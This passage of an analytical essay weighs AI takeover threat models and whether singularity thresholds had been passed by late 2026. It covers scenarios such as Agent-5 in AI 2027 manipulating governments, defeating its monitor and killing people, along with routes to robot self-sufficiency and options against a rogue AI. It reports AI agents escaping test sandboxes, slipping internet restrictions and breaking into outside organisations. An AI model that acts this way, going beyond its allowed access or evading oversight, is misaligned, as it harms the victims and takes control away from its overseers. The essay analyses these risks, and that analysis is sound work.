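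Nobody can check how long such inventions would take, which weakens this argument. Cells show that self-copying machines are possible, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and a faster designer would still have to do experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can be confident of losing without knowing how it will happen. That is reasonable if the superintelligence has plenty of time and materials, but that is the point in dispute. In their illustrative story, an escaped AI still needs human industry, so it weakens humanity with a disease while machines gradually take over people's work.

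Robots have a much larger role in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence called Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same claim to Beijing about America. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories for very high pay, following instructions on their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, about 20 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in an average month in 2025. The AI systems kill nearly everyone in mid-2030, by which time they no longer need human workers.

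The AIs in AI 2027 could have attempted a coup earlier. The notes to the scenario explain that Agent-5 waits because it cares much more about reliability than speed, and because in 2027 people are still ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. It would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, but could lose everything if a coup failed.

These accounts are scenarios, so they are not evidence that a takeover would succeed. But they all include a period in which AI systems acquire allies, factories or robots before they can do without people. Even authors who think humanity would lose do not expect AI to win just by taking over today's machines.

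### What machines need from people

The computers that run AI need constant electricity and cooling, and the systems that supply both depend on workers to deliver fuel, replace pumps, repair storm damage and cut back the trees near power lines. In August 2003 several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off, while a software fault kept the operators from noticing. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power.

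Replacing worn-out chips is even harder. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI system could take over the computers in TSMC's factories and still be unable to produce a chip if a supplier in another country stopped delivering a necessary chemical.

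Published failure data give some idea of how long existing chips would last. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI systems. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and 58.7 per cent of these stoppages, or about 246, came from problems with the accelerators. That is 1.5 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 10 per cent a year.

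Suppose that each of these faults destroys one chip and that nobody replaces it. If the failure rate λ stays constant, the share of chips still working after t years is

N(t) = e^(−λt)

and half of them have failed at

t = ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / 0.101 ≈ 6.8 years

This could be too pessimistic, because a restart fixes many faults, or too optimistic, because the chips sit in servers of eight and a single broken power supply or circuit board can disable all eight. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each of those stoppages had permanently disabled a whole server, the fleet would have lost half its capacity in about eight months.

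| Time without repairs | Chips left if each chip fault destroys one chip | Chips left if each hardware fault disables a server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 34% |
| 3 years | 74% | 4% |
| 7 years | 49% | Less than 0.1% |

The true figure is probably between the two columns, although old chips may fail faster than new ones. Losing half the chips would not stop the AI. If it ran as separate copies, it would have fewer of them.

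Electricity would probably run out much sooner. Data centres usually keep enough diesel to run their generators for a day or a few days. Gas-fired power stations need a continuous supply from pipelines, and coal-fired ones typically store enough fuel for weeks or a few months. Nuclear reactors can run for more than a year between refuellings, but their safety systems would shut them down if a fault went unaddressed. No country has tried to run its grid without staff, so any estimate is a guess, but a few weeks seems more plausible than seven years.

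A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, until its cooling pumps or electrical equipment failed. A superintelligence that expected trouble would presumably prepare several such sites. It could also survive as a stored file while the power was off, but it couldn't do anything until a person or a working machine started it again.

### Self-sufficiency

Machines would be self-sufficient if they could power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. Having many robots would not be enough, because a million robots that weld car doors cannot maintain a power station. Even a robot economy that made 99 per cent of its own equipment by weight could depend on people for computer chips, which weigh very little.

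Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, arrived at the same condition while testing whether AI could cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that he and two colleagues began as sceptics and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, and the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep operating without human support after society collapsed, because some people would survive the collapse.

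Causing human extinction is harder than holding power, since a ruler doesn't have to kill its subjects and may need them alive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI wouldn't need to hurry, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it. This is true only if the AI can maintain itself, since otherwise it would eventually stop running unless it kept people working to maintain it.

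### How fast could robots build robots?

Forethought uses "industrial explosion" to mean the rapid growth that might follow once AI and robots can expand physical industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Machines would become self-sufficient in the second phase. During the first phase, people would still do the physical work and could refuse to do it.

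The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He used American input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from the others to produce its goods. He then removed human labour as a limit and calculated how quickly the equipment could reproduce itself.

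In a simplified example with invented numbers, $100 worth of robots, factories and power stations produces $70 worth of new equipment a year, $10 of which replaces what wears out. The stock then grows at a rate of 60 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 months. If people consumed $20 of the output, growth would fall to 40 per cent and doubling would take about 21 months.

Binder's own calculation in *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1* concentrates production in the industries that matter most for growth. The results depend only moderately on the assumptions:

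| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Labour by robots and computers has a cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Labour has a cost, but all equipment runs day and night | 0.79 | 11 months |

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* adds further ways to speed up growth, such as using cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long. It also lets each industry use the cheapest method from any period since 1947, because older methods that needed many workers and little machinery become attractive when labour is plentiful. These additions raise Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

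AI 2027 reaches a similar figure with a cruder method. It estimates that a self-contained robot economy would double in about a year, and faster while it could buy materials from the human economy. One comparison it uses is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison leaves out the steel mills, mines and parts suppliers that the factory depends on. Binder's tables include them, so it is mildly reassuring that the two estimates agree, but their agreement doesn't show that robots could do all the work.

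Even at these rates, robots would take years to transform the world. The stock of industrial robots would have to double ten times to go from 5 million to about 5 billion, roughly one for every person of working age. That would take about 80 years at the 2025 growth rate of 9 per cent a year, ten years at one doubling a year, and three to seven years at the faster rates in Part 3. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling, which would shorten the time to ten weeks. Robots could multiply faster than the rest of industry for a while if existing factories switched to making them, as car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

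All these calculations start from the point at which machines can replace human labour. They do not estimate when that will happen, and today's humanoid robots are not close. A reader who shared Forethought's interview with Binder similarly objected that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. According to the summary in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder replies to those who expect governments to hold growth back that competition makes such restraint unstable and that growth would be roughly this fast even under heavy regulation.

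Energy is probably the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because energy equipment takes a relatively long time to generate enough value to replace itself. Electricity would therefore limit how fast a robot economy could grow and how long it could survive without people.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves, while automating research alone might not. An AI that could improve itself but not make its own hardware might become highly intelligent and still depend on others for that hardware.

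### Could people take the machines back?

If a self-sufficient AI spread around the world, people would have few good ways to remove it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own. He assumed an AI that threatened catastrophe and could function without human maintainers.

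| Option | Damage to people | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground | Loss of power, telephones and computers over wide areas, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield many electronics, and covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions |
| Shutting down the global Internet | Severe disruption to payments, public safety and essential services | Data can take many alternative routes, and a shutdown contains the AI without removing it |
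| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the tools too | Nobody has built such tools, and the restrictions that keep them safe might make them too weak |

Electromagnetic pulses are the clearest example of a remedy that could do more harm than the AI itself. Vermeer points out that using them would make sense only if they harmed the AI more than people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or backup systems, people might lose the computers and power they needed while the AI recovered. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the nuclear explosions that produce the pulses for the start of a war.

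The AI tools seemed more promising to him, although very speculative. A rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into, whereas those hunting it could use whole data centres. But a tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI might be hard to control for the same reason.

He concluded that existing tools might not work, that preventing a crisis is therefore especially important, and that countries should plan together before one happens. His study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, which he thought would probably be better when people knew where the AI was running. AI companies are now building emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

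These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the AI is self-sufficient. If it still needed human maintainers, people could stop maintaining it, much as the strikers in Berlin withheld their labour. That would be slow and painful, since hospitals and water pumps use the same grid as data centres. Still, people could choose which equipment to repair first, and would not have to find every copy of the AI. A robot workforce that could do the repairs would remove this option.

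### Power without devices

A president holds power without personally driving tanks or running power stations. Other people do that work because they accept the president's authority, expect pay or fear punishment. Control of devices is therefore not necessary for power, and an AI system might not need it either.

Advice can be enough to hold power. After President Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith spent months deciding which papers and visitors reached him. She held no office, but she influenced the government by choosing what he knew about. An AI that advised thousands of officials would be in a similar position, and could coordinate what it told them.

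In AI 2027, people lose control by relying on an AI's advice. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior American officials, who find it more useful than any employee. It adjusts its advice, trades favours and almost never breaks a rule. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but officials nearly always grant it. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The large build-up of robots comes after that, with the officials' approval.

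According to the scenario, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical lobbyist. That may be too confident, because ordinary lobbyists face rivals, journalists and officials who distrust them. In the story, Agent-5's political success depends heavily on its having defeated the system that was supposed to monitor it, and on its main critics having lost credibility because earlier warnings about AI did not come true.

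An AI could also pay to use machines instead of breaking into them. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might earn money by trading or by inventing things, then pay people to act for them. But wealth gives power only while other people honour the owner's claim to it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and an AI's accounts would be at least as easy to freeze if the authorities knew whose they were. The AI would therefore also need to hide that it owned the money.

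An AI could also hold public office. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual minister called Diella to oversee public procurement. Diella is far from superintelligent, and Rama remained responsible for it, so the appointment was closer to adopting new government software than to transferring power. But if a later government gave an AI minister real authority to award contracts, the AI could influence which roads and power stations the country built without controlling any devices or robots.

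Voluntary delegation can transfer power in the same way, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This transfer is hard to detect because following good advice looks much like obeying orders. Someone who accepts a doctor's recommendation 99 times out of 100 is still free to refuse. A government could test whether its officials are also free to refuse an AI's recommendations by running a drill like the one for ports. Officials would reject a few recommendations and check whether the AI complies and the work continues.

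A defender of the device-control criterion could answer that an AI with this much influence controls devices indirectly, through the people who operate them. That is true in a sense, but counting indirect influence would remove the criterion's main advantage, because engineers can trace a command to the official who gave it but not to the conversation that changed the official's mind. The criterion would then mean little more than that the superintelligence gets what it wants, and it would be as hard to measure as power itself.

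### What the criterion would need

The criterion would need a condition about supply to identify a superintelligence that could hold power through machines. The superintelligence would have to command most of the important physical capacity, keep it against the owners' wishes, and be able to power and repair the machines without the owners' consent. It would not have to do so without people, because a superintelligence that could pay or force enough workers to maintain its machines might rule for decades without being self-sufficient. The other conditions would still be necessary, because a colony of robots on the sea bed might maintain itself forever without ruling anyone.

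Engineers could check part of this condition before any conflict. For each power station or data centre, they could list the fuel, spare parts and skilled repairs that it needs in a year, then find out which ones machines could provide. A site that can supply 95 per cent of its own needs will still stop if the other 5 per cent includes an essential pump that only people can make. Engineers can't tell from inspecting the site whether workers would keep making the pump under an AI's orders, because that is a political question.

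The stronger criterion would still miss an AI adviser whose recommendations nobody dares to refuse. It would also be met later than the original one, because building a self-sufficient industry takes longer than gaining access to machines. In AI 2027, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, but the robots probably can't manage without people until 2029 at the earliest. Adding self-sufficiency would therefore make the criterion a better test of whether AI could keep power, but even less useful as a warning that people were about to lose it.

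## Has any of these thresholds been passed?

By November 2026, the heads of several AI companies had said that the singularity had begun or was close. They rarely said which event they meant, so anyone checking their claims has to test them against each definition separately.

### What the heads of AI companies claimed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the first of these claims in June 2025, when he wrote on his blog, in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not define the singularity, and he borrowed from writers who meant different things by it. Many writers since Vinge have preferred the image of an event horizon. "Takeoff", as Kahn explained in *Past the event horizon?* (2025), means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, which is closer to Good's idea. Altman also expected people to merge slowly with machines,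 as Kurzweil does, and he described progress as one smooth exponential curve. People can forecast from a smooth curve, though not past an event horizon, and Altman did make forecasts, including systems that produce new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027.

He said researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. He expected the change to come "bit by bit" while daily life stayed familiar. A claim this modest is hard to refute, because almost any improvement in AI is consistent with it.

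Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made a similar claim in January 2026. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His remark may mean only that the singularity is near. In July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. On 25 July Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch a decade earlier without expecting to see it themselves.

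Musk went further on 22 November, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He was responding to news of a mathematical proof, but he did not identify the model he meant or give any other evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out. Still, his is the only claim of these about a recognisable event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which was Vinge's threshold.

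### Two replies

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. People can still shut AI down, so technology has not escaped human control. Nobody has merged with a machine to become much smarter. People can still see some way into the future. Marcus called the idea that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists "laughable".

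He also pointed out that employers who had boasted of replacing workers with AI were quietly hiring people again. This is reasonable evidence about how much work AI can do in ordinary companies, but much weaker evidence about what a laboratory's best unreleased model can do, because companies might take years to reorganise around even a very capable system.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They gave two reasons why current AI does not qualify:

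- A language model cannot make itself smarter. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it, and improving it takes another training run that people start.
- "More intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so there is no single ladder that both are climbing.

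Fixed parameters do not rule out the process Good described, in which a machine designs a better machine. It could do that without changing itself, just as human engineers design computers without altering their own brains. What matters is how much of the work on each new model the previous models do. The second reason is stronger because it applies directly to any threshold that requires machines to exceed people in general intelligence. Chalmers addressed this problem by replacing general intelligence with particular capacities, each with its own threshold.

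### Have machines exceeded people?

AI has improved quickly on some tests. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By 24 July it was 30.2 per cent, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in its standard setup and 99.9 per cent in a setup that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. Whether a machine has matched people on this test therefore depends on whether "the machine" includes the model's supporting software.

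Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence. In September OpenAI said that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists this result with several others from the same week, including rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation that Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart. He describes the Riemann result as a claimed proof, and it could still turn out to contain an error.

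If the proof is correct, it achieves something no mathematician had managed in more than 160 years. But Alpöge worked on it with Claude, so it would show what a specialist and a machine can do together. Vinge would probably have called that intelligence amplification rather than the arrival of a superhuman machine.

The remaining failures are mostly in other kinds of work. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, answered Musk's post of 22 November by noting that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. His point about learning speed is harder to dismiss than his point about driving, which a superintelligence arguably doesn't need to do. Bostrom similarly compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because the system does not keep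 learning from experience.

In a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count in mid-2026, AI could do no more than two. The mathematics from November might change that count slightly, but it has no bearing on the screenplay task.

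There is also a dispute about how well test results predict ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long each would take a skilled person. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on such measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. One likely reason is that a test needs tasks a computer can mark, while real work often involves vague goals and missing information.

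METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure. As a result, nobody may be able to identify the day on which a model passes the best human researchers.

Vinge's threshold has probably not been passed if it requires a machine that exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does. Machines may already have passed the threshold for some of Chalmers's separate capacities, such as solving well-defined mathematical problems.

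### Is AI driving its own progress?

Walsh observed in 2016 that people did the work of improving AI, but AI now does some of it. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's IPO prospectus, as summarised in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic also reported that month that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although these figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

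OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement.

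All of these are measures of how much work AI does. The threshold depends on whether that work makes AI progress faster.

#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on this question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. They studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews.

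METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

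METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made research about two-thirds faster.

This is much less than other figures from the same company suggest:

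| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed by the average engineer per day | 45-fold | 2024 |
| Productivity reported by staff using the best internal model | About 12-fold | Working without AI |
| Revenue per employee | 4.7-fold | The previous year |
| Pace of improvement of the models | 1.9-fold | Before October 2025 |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the productivity figure comes partly from informal polls, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Some of the gap between productivity and progress may also be real, because writing 45 times as much code does not produce 45 times as many good ideas, and research needs experiments that take time to run. If both the 12-fold rise in productivity and the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress were accurate, the pace would rise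 with roughly the fourth root of productivity, and doubling the pace again would require staff to become about 16 times more productive. But the better internal models arrived only recently, so the test scores may not yet reflect their full effect.

METR's estimate warrants caution. Its staff could not publish most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR raised two further possibilities: the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The first would fit Naam's findings well. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development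 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

#### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration that is more precise than anything the executives offered. The company meets it if AI progress has doubled in speed compared with a baseline rate, or if the company expects it to, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of that increase.

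In August Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of that report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

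The safety policy also has a stricter test, which a model passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to passing it.

#### Will the acceleration continue?

Progress at twice the old speed is not yet an intelligence explosion. If the pace holds, each year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But suppose the pace doubles again after every two years' worth. Anthropic has just completed two years' worth, so the next two would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on, and progress would become infinite within a year. This example is invented, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

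Tom Davidson, whose parameter r describes the same question, separates the feedback loop into three stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's findings reveal about each of them:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. This effect is much stronger than he had thought.
2. More labour produces more total research effort. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that such a shortage would stop progress almost immediately, but it could still do so later.
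3. More research effort produces better AI. This also looks somewhat stronger, since part of the recent progress came from new training methods that made AI easier to improve.

He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but he has only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that an explosion will follow, which he considers "far from inevitable". The evidence bears much more directly on automation than on an explosion. METR's staff saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

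Kendiukhov suggested looking for a lasting upward bend in the curve of AI progress. METR has found a bend, although it comes from one company and covers about a year. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the bend is clear only in data that include unreleased models. According to Zvi, people looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.

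Chalmers's threshold has not been passed, because it requires each generation of AI to create a more intelligent one, and people still do too much of that work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting them. AI has arguably begun to contribute to its own improvement, with people still involved. This is close to what Altman claimed in 2025 and well short of what Good described.

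### Has economic growth jumped?

World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures quoted by Mint, and has been growing by roughly 3 per cent a year. Growth ten times faster would add about $35 trillion in a year. Nothing like that has happened, and Hanson's next growth mode, in which output doubles every week or two, is even further away.

Parts of the AI industry are growing explosively. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the world's present annual output in a little over three years. Either its growth must slow dramatically or the world economy must change beyond recognition. The history of von Foerster's formula is a good reason to expect a slowdown.

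Anthropic's nine-month revenue is still only about 0.03 per cent of a year's world output. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and says this is probably too low. Spread over six years, that impact would equal about 3 per cent of present world output a year, which is large but much less than an industrial revolution every few years would produce.

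In 2025, Altman mentioned another route to rapid growth, in which people build the first million humanoid robots and those robots then run the supply chain that makes more. At the 2025 sales rate, the first million would take about 140 years, so production would have to grow greatly before this loop could start.

The growth threshold is the easiest to judge, but as Kokotajlo warned, people could lose control of AI before anything unusual appears in the output figures.

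### Have people lost control?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could find weaknesses in computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

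The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents reached one company's systems and obtained some data. The table shows how the attack scored on the five conditions for controlling a device.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes | The agents got into another company's infrastructure over the internet |
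| Authority | Partly | They gained access to some systems and data, not to the whole platform |
| Persistence | Not shown | The attack lasted about three days |
| Coordination | Yes | Hundreds of agents worked toward the same goal |
| Exclusivity | No | Hugging Face kept its platform, and OpenAI could shut the models down |

This is a far smaller share of the world's connected devices than any of the botnets held, but the coordination is new. A botnet's devices work together because a human operator sends them all the same commands, whereas these agents organised themselves, although their developers had meant to keep them isolated.

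Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The newsletter Telling the Future describes an intrusion into an Australian government website, attempts on other government and university sites, and the theft of data from private companies. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were presumably minor, since that description would cover a lot of bad behaviour that harmed nobody.

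#### Carelessness or loss of control?

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack showed "incompetence on both sides". He said that engineers isolate dangerous programs all the time, and that he had helped design a system that lets Britain's health service work safely on confidential data. Marcus said that a person had launched the test, and that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack if they had been running.

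Both points persuasively explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack once they could. They also aren't very reassuring about the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access and opportunity among the conditions for losing control, and careless configuration provides both. If a leading AI company can isolate its agents this badly while testing their hacking ability, less experienced users will probably do worse.

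Brian Jackson of the consulting company Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The condition that AI sustain itself is close to self-sufficiency, which no AI system has. The condition about goals seems less important, because a system that relentlessly pursues a goal people gave it can be as hard to stop as one that sets its own. The Conficker worm was hard to stop even though it had no goals.

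The July attack was not a lasting loss of control under most definitions that governments and researchers use, because people contained it without extreme effort or loss. It might count under a broad reading of the European definition, since for a few days OpenAI did not reliably direct its own agents.

#### The pauses

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

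These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI could still stop systems it knew about on computers it controlled. They also suggest that the company had not reached the soft point of no return, since it was willing to accept delays. But pausing a training run is much easier than switching off a system that runs hospitals or power grids, because no customers depend on a training run. Pausing a run also doesn't require searching for escaped copies.

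The pauses did not last. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and METR found his company moving at about twice its old speed while METR's staff were there. Marcus thinks greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off. If he is right, people still have control in one sense, but anyone who predicts that they will use it has to assume that the incentives will change.

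Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). His forecast implies that people still had some control when he made it.

### Would anyone notice?

Vinge described symptoms that might appear as the singularity approached. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment became real. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. He expected the singularity itself to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the event that triggered it would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

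Some of these symptoms are easy to find in 2026. Altman's remark that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" almost restates the symptom about radical ideas. The evidence on jobs is more mixed, because some companies have begun hiring again. But symptoms that the singularity is approaching can't be used to date its arrival. They could continue for decades, and people noticed several of them as the railways and the telegraph spread.

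The prediction about surprise has some support. Anthropic first warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. This delay occurs partly because the research behind a new model is months old by the time the model does well on a test. Outsiders lack Anthropic's detailed records of its work, so they will usually find out even later.

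Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that an exponential curve looks equally steep from every point, so the feeling of standing at a critical point is not evidence of one. Altman had made the same observation to explain why living through the singularity would feel manageable. Seth's use of it is better, because it is equally true of an exponential curve that never leads to superintelligence. It doesn't apply to METR's result, however, because a doubling of the growth rate changes the curve itself, and people with good enough data can measure that change as it happens.

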